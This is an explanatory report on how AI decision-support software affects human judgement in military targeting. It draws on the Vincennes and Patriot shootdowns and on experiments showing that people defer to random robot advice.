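# How AI Decision Support Affects Human Judgement in Military Targeting

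## What targeting software recommends and what the human reviewer must judge

A decision-support system (DSS) is software that analyses data and gives a person information, rankings or recommendations, but formally leaves the decision to that person. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, for example to pick out aircraft on air-defence radar. Newer ones rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples, and they play a larger part in choosing whom and what to strike. Israel's military has used two of these newer systems, the Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza, and US forces used another, Maven, in the 2026 war with Iran.

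Evidence conflicts on how the software's recommendations affect the reviewer's attention, reasoning and willingness to object. In some experiments people deferred to bad advice, while in others trained personnel rejected good advice. Understanding either result requires knowing what the reviewer's job is and where the software's part of the work ends.

### Kinds of system, and the case for them

Older decision support systems (DSS) mostly follow fixed rules. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and a user can check the calculation by hand. A machine-learning system classifies an object as a missile because it resembles objects labelled "missile" in its training data. Such a system can handle problems for which nobody could write out the rules, but its users often cannot tell why it produced a given output,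 and its failures are harder to foresee. Arthur Holland Michel draws this contrast in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a survey he wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

Systems also range from those that describe to those that predict and prescribe. A descriptive system might identify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. As an example of a prescriptive one, the ICRC cites an output that gives 85% confidence that an object is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery as the best response. Other tools fall between the two, such as those that search intelligence reports, map who telephones whom, match weapons to targets or estimate a bomb's effect on its surroundings. A command-and-control system may combine several of these tools on one screen.

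Militaries have good reasons to want this software. Before a strike, a commander has to locate and identify the target, learn what surrounds it and choose a weapon, and the relevant imagery, intercepts and reports may exceed what any staff can read. Software can search all of it without the effects of fatigue or stress. Holland Michel cites a tool that cut one planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Better identification would also serve civilians, since international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in war, obliges commanders to take all feasible precautions against harming them and to assess information from all available sources. Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that decision support systems could both improve military decisions and protect civilians, though she sees much of that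 potential in decisions made well away from the tactical level.

Much of this is still expectation. Cutting 16 hours to 20 minutes saves time, but it does not show that the resulting strikes are better chosen. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that people who use the words "support" and "assist" assume a benefit before anyone has shown it.

### One recommendation, from sensor to approval

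The targeting cycle is the sequence in which a force finds, identifies, selects, approves, strikes and reassesses a target. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) both divide it into six phases. These are the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of available weapons, the commander's decision, the strike, and assessment of its results. For targets known in advance, the cycle can take weeks or months. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the staff does the same work under time pressure, and the Joint Chiefs accept that it may know less about the target before the strike.

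Suppose, then, that a force is watching a farm warehouse at the edge of a village behind enemy lines.

Satellite images and drone video arrive first. The software compares them over time and reports that eleven lorries have come to the warehouse after dark in four nights, compared with almost none in the previous month. A program is well suited to counting lorries at thousands of buildings, but an analyst must judge whether the change means anything. A harvest or a daytime fuel queue could also put lorries on the road at night. Airwars, an organisation that monitors civilian harm, says in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, its interactive account of a fictional strike, that programs that look for anomalies may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary variation. The analyst also needs to know how old the newest image is and what the sensors could not see, including the inside of the building.

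The program then compares the traffic, the building and two phones that travelled with the lorries against sites that analysts previously labelled as rocket stores, and it finds a close resemblance. The value of that result depends on the labelled examples. If they included many rocket stores and few busy farms, the program will classify a busy farm as resembling a rocket store. The reviewer must reach what NATO calls positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that an entity, defined by its function and its location, is a valid military objective. In the warehouse case, the location is firmly established, but the function is inferred. Systems that assess people have the same weakness. In her Lieber Institute essay, Greipl describes a system that classifies a civilian with a disability as a threat because its training data did not include the person's way of walking or assistive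 device.

The program expresses the match as a score, 0.87. At best, this is the chance that the building stores rockets, and only if somebody has checked, on cases like this one, that about 87% of buildings with that score turn out to be rocket stores. The score does not measure whether a strike would be justified or lawful. Somebody also had to choose the score at which a building becomes a candidate for attack. In the Airwars story, the system rates residents from one to ten and classes everyone at seven or above as a member of the opposing army. The man at the centre of the story scores exactly seven, so a slightly higher threshold would have excluded him.

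The warehouse then ranks fourteenth on a list of sixty. Software can sort such a list by each target's importance to the enemy, its urgency and which aircraft are free. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a "cut line" on the list, an estimate of how far down the available resources will stretch, and number fourteen is well above it. A high rank reflects military value and available means, so a target can rank high on thin evidence. The reviewer has to ask whether hitting the warehouse advances the commander's objectives, because the Joint Chiefs expressly do not want staffs "simply servicing a list of targets". Under both doctrines, a staff first validates a candidate against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, and ranks it afterwards. A program can produce the match, score and rank all at once, in which case the analyst sees the warehouse's rank before validating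 it as a target.

The reviewer sees a summary, a few good images and a list of reasons. To judge whether the recommendation is wrong, the reviewer may need material that the summary leaves out, such as the raw video, a source that the program did not use, or the no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected places. The reviewer must also check that the intelligence is still current. For targets that are easy to mischaracterise, or that may serve civilians as well as the enemy, a US commander can ask intelligence agencies for a second opinion, which doctrine calls vetting. Vetting is optional, and the answer clarifies the risk but does not bind the commander. How much the reviewer checks depends heavily on the time available. In an Airwars account, a fictional analyst has three minutes, scrolls through machine-translated posts with no way to verify them, skips the remaining evidence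 and confirms the score.

A legal adviser and a specialist in civilian harm take over from the analyst. NATO reminds its staffs that calling something a target does not make an attack on it lawful, so the two must decide whether the warehouse is a military objective, and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A collateral damage estimation tool helps them estimate that harm. It calculates a score from the weapon, how the force will deliver it, the type of target and the distance to nearby civilians. If the score is above a certain threshold, a higher commander decides. Here the score is low because the nearest house is 200 metres away.

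The collateral damage estimate may also be badly wrong. If the warehouse does hold rockets, they will explode too, and US investigators have recorded that the estimation method leaves out such secondary explosions. The ICRC survey gives two examples. Before a 2015 strike on an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawijah, Iraq, the tool predicted low collateral damage. A military official said during the later investigation that knowing what the building was should have made it unreasonable to assume the estimate was accurate. In Mosul in March 2017, an estimate failed to account for a secondary explosion, and the strike caused 105 civilian casualties. Such tools may also miss people walking or driving past. Even a perfect forecast would not settle whether a strike is lawful, since no calculation shows how many expected deaths are too many. The ICRC holds that humans must make this determination.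 Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

The commander with authority to engage receives the result as a package with a target, a weapon, a time and a damage estimate. He must judge whether this strike, now, is better than the alternatives, but a package built around one strike may not include any. The force could watch the warehouse for two more days, stop the lorries on an empty road, use a smaller bomb, or decide that eleven lorries do not matter enough. Armies already recognise what the ICRC calls "tactical patience", slowing down to reduce civilian casualties. Holland Michel notes that specialists may adjust a strike plan until the damage estimate falls, in a good-faith effort to spare civilians, and that they can end up doing this instead of asking whether to strike at all.

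After approval, somebody has to watch the target area and be ready to cancel the strike, because civilians may enter before the bomb lands. After the strike, the force has to find out what it hit, or it cannot know how often the software's recommendations are right.

Deliberation here means weighing the evidence for and against a strike, the alternatives, and the harm to civilians before deciding. In the warehouse case, several people share this work, and each has a chance to stop the process. In the ICRC survey, Holland Michel worries most that a complex DSS can combine steps that people used to take separately into a single output. The last person in the chain then decides only whether to rely on the system.

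### The errors people make with advice

Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. An analyst shows it if the software labels a warehouse a rocket store, she notices grain sacks in one of the images, and she confirms the label anyway. If the force then bombs the warehouse and it held only grain, the force has made a commission error by acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is a failure to notice or act because the system raised no alert. One occurs if three families have moved into the barn next door, the software does not flag them, and nobody looks.

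Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate calls for. The analyst opened the raw video for each of her first fifty recommendations, found all fifty sound, and now opens it for one in ten. Checking so rarely would be a sensible use of her time if the system almost never erred. It is complacent when one recommendation in ten is wrong and each of those could kill a family. Complacency differs from automation bias, which concerns the weight a person gives to an output, but one can reinforce the other.

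People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting or discounting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is good. In a targeting cell, this caution is sometimes safe, but it can be dangerous when the advice is a warning. The ICRC survey describes an operator who ignores a correct alert that civilians may be near the target because earlier alerts of the same kind were false. A single faulty output can make operators disregard later ones.

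The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the software's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An analyst achieves this if she confirms the real rocket stores and rejects the granaries. Her approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether she has, because a high rate may result from good recommendations or careless review. Telling the difference requires knowing what each target really was, which experimenters can arrange but armies in the field often cannot.

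Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a tool for it, happens more slowly. An analyst who has spent a year reading the program's labels may find when the network fails that she can no longer tell a rocket transporter from a grain lorry on her own, and that she has also become worse at judging whether the labels are correct.

### Why people lean on advice

The most obvious reason reviewers take shortcuts is the effort that checking requires. Checking the warehouse properly might take an hour and confirming it a few seconds, and the list has fifty-nine other entries. The force bought the system largely to save people that time, so it makes little sense to treat every shortcut as laziness. Pressure makes shortcuts more tempting. The ICRC survey stresses that people in combat juggle many demands on their attention, and that showing them every uncertainty behind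 an output can overload them and make their decisions worse.

Advice from software also seems expert, because the software has processed more data than the reviewer ever will and gives its results as precise numbers. Experience then seems to confirm that impression. According to Holland Michel, after a long unbroken run of correct outputs, operators are more likely to dismiss the possibility of an error, even when they know the error rate. They are also less likely to consider uncertainties when the output agrees with what they already believed, so a reviewer is least able to catch the mistakes she shares with the program. In the Lieber Institute essay, Greipl adds that militaries tend to embrace the view that these systems are scientifically neutral, so an officer who doubts the output has to argue against that view as well.

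A recommendation on file makes responsibility for the decision feel shared. An organisation can treat a low damage estimate as proof that it took due care, regardless of what the estimate left out. Some scholars suspect that heavy use of DSS gives people a "moral buffer" against the ethical weight of what they do, but the ICRC survey reports this as speculation, and it remains so until somebody tests it. The ICRC's position, however, is that legal responsibility stays with the individuals who decide and with their commanders, and that nobody can transfer it to a program.

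Much of the research behind these explanations concerns older, rule-based tools. Holland Michel found relatively few studies of how people work with machine-learning systems, and even fewer in military settings.

### When human review lowers the share of wrong strikes

A force that puts a person between recommendation and strike hopes that fewer wrong recommendations will get through. A little arithmetic shows when that hope is justified. Let $p$ be the system's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. Let $w$ be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer approves, and $c$ the share of right ones that she approves. Wrong approvals then make up $(1-p)w$ of all recommendations and right approvals $pc$, so the share of approved recommendations that are wrong is

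$$\frac{(1-p)w}{(1-p)w + pc}$$

Take a system with $p = 0.9$ and feed the reviewer 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 wrong.

| What the reviewer approves | Wrong ones approved | Right ones approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Half the wrong, 95% of the right | 50 | 855 | about 5.5% |
| Half of both | 50 | 450 | 10% |
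| 90% of the wrong, half of the right | 90 | 450 | about 16.7% |

If a reviewer approves every recommendation, the error rate among approved strikes is the system's own. The reviewer in the second row catches half of the errors and nearly halves that rate, but also rejects 45 good recommendations. The reviewer in the third row rejects half of all recommendations, yet an approved strike is exactly as likely to be wrong as it would be without review. This is because $w$ and $c$ cancel whenever they are equal, leaving an error rate of $1-p$. Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer is more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one.

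A suspicious reviewer does reduce the number of wrong strikes, in this case from 100 to 50, and that reduction is what matters to the people in the wrong buildings. But the reviewer achieves it by rejecting correct and wrong targets at the same rate. If the force still wants 1,000 approved targets, it will ask the system for 2,000 recommendations, and the number of wrong strikes will return to 100.

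The last row of the table describes a reviewer who does harm. She is stricter with recommendations that surprise her than with those she expects, and in her sector the program's wrong recommendations happen to be the ones she expects.

Accuracy may fall because opponents deceive and change their habits, which the ICRC warns can quickly make training data obsolete. If $p$ drops from 0.9 to 0.7 while the reviewer in the second row works exactly as before, the wrong share of her approvals rises from about 5.5% to about 18%. The formula also counts only commission errors. It leaves out the families in the barn whom no alert mentioned. It also leaves out a correctly identified rocket store where the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, unless "right" covers the legal judgement as well as the identification.

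To tell right recommendations from wrong ones, a reviewer needs a source that the program did not use, skill in reading the raw material, or knowledge of the place, and enough time to use it. The ICRC therefore asks for systems whose outputs people can check against another source of information. An analyst who has only the program's summary of its own evidence will approve right and wrong recommendations at similar rates, however wary she is.

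## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns: too little and too much reliance in air defence

In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner although their consoles held correct data about it. In 2003 US Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly fighters after misidentifying them, in at least one case because the software had misclassified the aircraft. The inquiries only partly support attributing the 1988 shootdown to too little reliance on a machine and the 2003 shootdowns to too much.

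### Seven minutes on the USS Vincennes

The USS Vincennes was a Navy cruiser with the Aegis combat system, which connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. On 3 July 1988 it was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the airliner, killing about 290 people. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments from two officers senior to him. The ship's data tapes let his team compare what Aegis measured, second by second, with what the crew remembered.

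The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, intelligence staff had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another US ship, the Stark, a year earlier. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the airline timetable and reported no such flight, partly because the room was dark, Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late and its route crossed a time zone.

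Aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, which reply to radio queries with a code. Civil and military aircraft both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft reply in Mode II. Flight 655 replied in Mode III, with the code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. But one operator on the Vincennes was also querying aircraft through a separate control box, which received replies only from an area he had to move by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off, then left the area set on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the aircraft flew away. The box picked up a Mode II reply with the code 1100, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so he announced an F-14. Another crew member then typed "F-14" beside the track on a large shared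 display.

Soon the whole crew was using the label. The captain's air-warfare adviser told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, but told the crew to warn it first. The crew addressed their warnings on the military distress frequency to an "Iranian fighter" and later to an "Iranian F-14". They also sent warnings on the civil distress frequency, which Fogarty thought the airliner's busy pilot was probably not monitoring. One officer saw the aircraft slowly gaining height, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

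When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held his fire because nobody had detected the radar emissions that an F-14 might give off. He was also busy with the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, throwing books and loose equipment to the floor. When the aircraft was 12 to 15 miles away, the operator who coordinated tactical information began calling out that it was losing height, but it was at around 12,000 feet and climbing. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the warning on without checking the readout on the console in front of him, and Rogers turned the firing key. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

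The ship's own report that day shows how far the crew's picture had moved from the recorded data.

| | Aegis data at launch | What the ship reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Aircraft type | No measurement | F-14 |

Thirty-three seconds after the missiles hit it, the falling aircraft passed through 7,800 feet. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor's recollection of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles came from the altitude reading at that moment.

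A reading from after the missiles hit cannot explain the warnings before launch. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit the scenario he already believes. Fogarty also thought it possible that the operator had read out the falling range and others had mistaken it for altitude. According to a popular account, Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History*, the computer's numbering was to blame because Rogers asked about the airliner by an old track number, 4474, which by then belonged to a US Navy jet that was descending. The US Department of Defense timeline does show an operator briefly selecting track 4474, by then an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the ship later reported. But this explanation is possible rather than proven. Fogarty's team found no moment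 when two aircraft shared a number, and the public timeline, from which censors cut many entries, contains no such question from Rogers.

### Correct data, but no identification

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use the Vincennes as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. Their source is *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The brief cites a 2018 magazine article for this claim.

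Fogarty's findings do not support the claim. Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, course, speed, altitude and IFF code, but these data did not identify the aircraft, and the ship's radar operators could not tell how large it was. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his comments that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Aegis can assign an identity to a track automatically, but the examples in CSET's comparison are broad classes such as friend, unknown and hostile. The crew supplied the identities that the investigation records, "unknown-assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

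The correct data made it much more likely that the aircraft was an airliner, but could not prove it, because Iranian military aircraft also answered in Mode III and sometimes flew along airline routes. Two operators on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, read the same civil signal and took the aircraft for a pilgrim flight. They said they told an officer, but he did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat, but his decision was easier because it was not heading for his ship.

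The senior officers disagreed about whether better use of the data would have saved the airliner. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied on the system's information alone, he "might not have engaged". Crowe thought the errors made little difference. He argued that without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe's argument is more convincing about the label than about the descent, because Rogers had already held fire once while the aircraft was labelled an F-14. But the aircraft was much closer by the time he fired, and nobody can separate the effect of the false descent report from the effect of the shorter distance.

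The adviser who passed on the false report of a descent gave the system's data too little weight because he trusted his colleagues. He said that he "reacted to people" whom he had worked with and knew to be reliable. No one in the published testimony gives distrust of the computer as a reason for overlooking its data, so calling this algorithm aversion misdescribes what went wrong. The adviser trusted his colleagues partly because he had no time to check, and the displays made checking harder. The large screens that he and Rogers used could not show current altitude, so an officer who wanted to know whether the aircraft was climbing had to look away to a smaller readout.

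Most of the remedies the officers proposed followed from this. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF box whose listening area would follow the selected aircraft. He also suggested live missile exercises in which some drones would fly like airliners, and radio warnings that quoted the aircraft's own IFF code, so that its pilot would know the warning was for him. Crowe asked for a way to separate crucial information from the rest, and wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the crew's assessment just before firing. Fogarty recommended no discipline, but Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check what he told his captain. The defence secretary had the letter withdrawn.

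### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, its crews appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crews also shot down a British and a US fighter, killing three airmen, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

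The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. on 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a Patriot battery mistook it for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and destroyed it.

That mistake began in the software. Patriot compares a track's speed, altitude, angle of descent and other features with pre-programmed criteria. According to The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, those criteria were very broad and covered missiles from around the world. The Tornado met them, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that British investigators suspected the Tornado's IFF equipment had lost power, although it appeared to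 the aircrew to be working.

The battery was also operating in what the investigators called autonomous mode. Here "autonomous" meant that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. FlightGlobal links this to the battery's communications equipment, and a press report in the AI Incident Database says the crew had no direct line to battalion headquarters, which they could have asked about friendly aircraft nearby. The crew fired under rules that allowed self-defence. The Cove puts the time from classification to the destruction of the aircraft at three minutes, including the missile's flight, so the crew had less than that to decide.

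It is hard to say how much of this was automation bias, because the crew had little information that contradicted the classification, and the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm it. Knowledge of the enemy might have made them doubt it. British defence sources in the same press report said that the crew was inexperienced and had no specific training on the likely Iraqi threat. Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground forces during the war. Every time a battery's software classified a track as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, it was wrong, so review could help only if the crew refused to fire. However, no crew could have known on the third day of the air campaign that all these classifications would be wrong.

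The British inquiry blamed several factors. In a statement to Parliament, the defence minister Ivor Caplin said that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that no single cause was to blame (Caplin 2004). The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Panavia Tornado GR Mk 4A ZG710, Sunday 23 March 2003* lists contributory factors including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine, crew training, the battery's autonomous operation, IFF procedures, the Tornado's own IFF equipment and the routing of aircraft.

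The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed all three incidents. It concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that the troops should have had a larger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also found that the means of telling friend from enemy had performed poorly and that the force could not combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors. The panel called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

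Giving the troops a larger role would not by itself have saved the Tornado. A person who must press a button but has only the software's symbol and an unanswered query to go on will usually press it. Better data from other sensors, or a working line to headquarters, would have given the crew something to check the symbol against.

### Whether doctrine and training explain the difference

Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems in the 2024 CSET brief because both work so similarly. Each lets a crew choose how much to automate. Operators can identify each track by hand or leave that to the software. The software can also pick out threats and wait for a person to fire, or fire by itself unless somebody stops it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and the Navy taught their people to use these options differently, and that this shaped how far each crew relied on the system.

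Kahn and colleagues cite a 2002 Army manual that made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and Army training that researchers criticised as "rote drills". Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had added to its reputation. John Hawley, who studied the system at the Army Research Laboratory, wrote that crews had learned a habit of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In the Navy, according to the brief, several trained sailors share the work of identifying each track, and their training manual includes a warning that parts of Aegis may fail.

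The case for the Army half is reasonably good. The British investigators named firing doctrine and training, and the American panel reached a similar conclusion, naming operating philosophy and protocols. CSET notes that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was running in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Operators in those cases had the formal power to refuse, but it did not prevent the shootdowns. This fits Hawley's view that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew works as a fully automatic one. It also means that the default setting in the manual cannot have directly caused those shootdowns, whatever habits it encouraged.

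The evidence on the Navy is much weaker. The training manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. The Navy may also have written it with the accident in mind. The manual's advice is less sceptical than it first sounds. It says that IFF equipment may malfunction, but that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Patriot crew that followed this advice on 23 March 2003 would have fired at the Tornado.

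The comparison has other limits. The accidents were 15 years apart and involved different enemies, crews and rules. The Army's case for speed rested partly on ballistic missiles, which leave even less time to respond than an approaching aircraft does. Kahn and colleagues also compare only accidents. Nobody can say which approach led to better decisions overall without knowing how often each service's crews caught a false alarm, or fired correctly because they trusted the system.

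Fogarty's findings support a more modest version of the claim. On the voyage to the Gulf, Rogers had reorganised his control room so that his best air-warfare officer sat beside him as adviser. The officer who would normally have coordinated the ship's air defence was inexperienced and now acted largely as a console operator. The adviser also had to talk to other ships by radio, which left him less able to assess the aircraft. The operator who called out the false descent thought the coordinator was weak and took on a leading role himself. Crist wrote that the reorganisation had in effect removed a double check. Rogers had made the change to get better advice, and it affected what his crew relied on even though nobody had taught them to distrust Aegis.

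### What carries over to target recommendations

Aegis and Patriot applied fixed rules to moving objects and gave their crews minutes at most to decide. Newer machine-learning software often infers what a building is for or what a person's role is. The accidents therefore cannot show how often an analyst will accept a bad recommendation from such software, but some features of the accidents would recur in a targeting cell.

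A guess can be mistaken for a fact once someone enters it into a system. On the Vincennes, a crew member typed "F-14" onto a screen, and Crist described the result as "a positive, authoritative identification". The label then appeared beside the radar's measurements, and nothing on the screen marked it as one man's mistaken inference. An analyst may face the same problem if a target file on a warehouse lists "rocket store" next to the building's coordinates. She needs to know which entries come from a sensor, which from a program and which from a colleague. Otherwise she may treat two entries that rest on the same mistake as separate evidence.

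Missing information also misled both crews. The airliner's silence on the radio seemed to fit a hostile fighter, and the Tornado's failure to answer the IFF query seemed to fit a missile. Broken equipment or a busy pilot would have produced the same silence. In a planned strike, imagery that shows no civilians can mislead in the same way if the drone recorded it at the wrong time of day.

Setting the breadth of Patriot's missile criteria is like setting the score at which targeting software proposes a building or person for attack, because both require someone to decide in advance how many false alarms to accept. Investigators could read Patriot's criteria afterwards and conclude that they were too broad. A learned model may have no such list, in which case a force can find the fault only by testing the model on cases with known answers.

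The largest differences between these shootdowns and a planned strike are time and danger. Rogers believed that an aircraft was about to attack his ship, and the Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to hit them. They could have died if they had waited, which is a strong reason to fire on doubtful evidence, whatever system is in use. A staff planning a strike on a warehouse is seldom in danger and can usually wait, send another drone or ask another agency. If it uses that time, it should find mistakes that neither crew had time to look for. But an officer with three days to review sixty targets may spend no longer on each one than Rogers had.

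Mistakes are harder to discover in planned strikes than in air defence. The Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14 at 7.19 that morning, Greenwich time. Less than eight hours later, the task force commander reported that an airliner was overdue at Dubai. If a force mistakenly bombs a grain store behind enemy lines, there is no missed arrival to reveal the error, and the strike may stay in the records as a success.

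## Simulated drone strikes with random robot advice

Experiments can count mistakes that would stay hidden in a real campaign, because the experimenter knows the right answer to every case. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which civilians flew simulated drone missions alongside a robot that gave random advice. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell sharply.

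### The task

Each participant visited twelve destinations with a drone that flew itself. At each one, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flashed up for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemy, and four with a tilde, meaning civilian ally. One of the photographs then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember which mark it had carried.

The participant chose "enemy" or "ally" and rated her confidence from 0 to 100. The robot gave its opinion, and she answered and rated her confidence again. The robot then commented once more, repeating any disagreement if she had kept her answer, and she decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. She never learned whether she had been right.

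The robot could not process the images. Its program disagreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials, whether or not that answer was correct, so its advice was no better than chance. Participants did not know this. The robot introduced itself as programmed to process such imagery but fallible, and told them that the final decisions were theirs.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so participants could not protect the innocent simply by never firing.

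### How often people changed their answers

The 135 people in Experiment 1 were undergraduates with an average age of 21. About half sat near a life-sized humanoid robot that turned towards the images, gestured and changed its facial expression. The rest saw the same robot projected at the same height. The robot's physical presence did not detectably affect how often people changed their minds.

Experiment 2 was online, with 423 US adults (average age 42). Each worked with one of three virtual robots: the same humanoid, a box-like machine that spoke the same lines, or an identical machine that gave its advice in a text box.

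| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Identifications reversed after it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on force reversed after it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A decision on force counts as reversed if the participant fired after first answering "ally", or withdrew after first answering "enemy".

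In Experiment 2, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when the humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when the talking machine did and 65.1% when the text box did. Removing the face and voice barely reduced the effect. The text box result is the most relevant to targeting, since targeting software has neither.

These percentages are shares of trials. A university press release, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), instead gives a share of people, stating that about two-thirds let a robot change their minds. The switching rate is the share of trials in which a person changes an initial answer after receiving advice. Across all of Experiment 1, including the trials in which the robot agreed, it was about 30%.

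### How much judgement people kept

Suppose that participants in Experiment 1 had reversed 58.3% of their answers blindly, regardless of whether the first answer was right. They would have kept 41.7% of their correct answers and corrected 58.3% of their wrong ones. If their first answers were as accurate in those trials as in the experiment overall, the share correct after the robot disagreed would have been

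$$0.721 \times 0.417 + 0.279 \times 0.583 \approx 0.46$$

They actually got 53.8% right, nearly eight points better, so they must have reversed their answers more often when the robot happened to be correct. On the same assumption, participants gave up about 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their wrong ones, the only pair of reversal rates that produces both the 58.3% and the 53.8%. Holbrook and colleagues also found in their published regression that the odds of a reversal were about 2.3 times as high when the first answer had been wrong.

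Participants had some ability to tell good disagreement from bad, but far too little to benefit from this robot. Most of their first answers were right, so most of the robot's disagreements were wrong. To break even, they needed to reverse wrong answers about 2.6 times as often as correct ones, but the actual figure was about 1.35. Averaged over all twelve trials, their final accuracy comes to roughly 63%, compared with 72% for their first answers.

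Experiment 2 does not fit this calculation. If participants had reversed 67.3% of their answers regardless of whether they were correct, 44.8% would have ended up correct, but the published figure is 41.3%. Taken literally, this means they gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, yet the regression for the same experiment shows the opposite. Both results could hold if participants had initially been right in at least 75% of the trials where the robot then disagreed. That is hard to believe, because they were right 65% of the time overall and the robot's disagreement did not depend on their accuracy. The switching rates for the three robots do average to 67.3%, so the accuracy figure is more doubtful than the switching rate. Until someone explains the discrepancy, Experiment 1 is the better guide to how much accuracy people lost.

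### Confidence and the robot's apparent intelligence

People who changed their answer when the robot disagreed had been less confident beforehand than those who kept theirs. Their initial confidence averaged 49 in Experiment 1 and 50 in Experiment 2, compared with 66 and 67 for those who kept their answer. Changing their answer did little to raise their confidence, which afterwards averaged 48 in Experiment 1 and 54 in Experiment 2.

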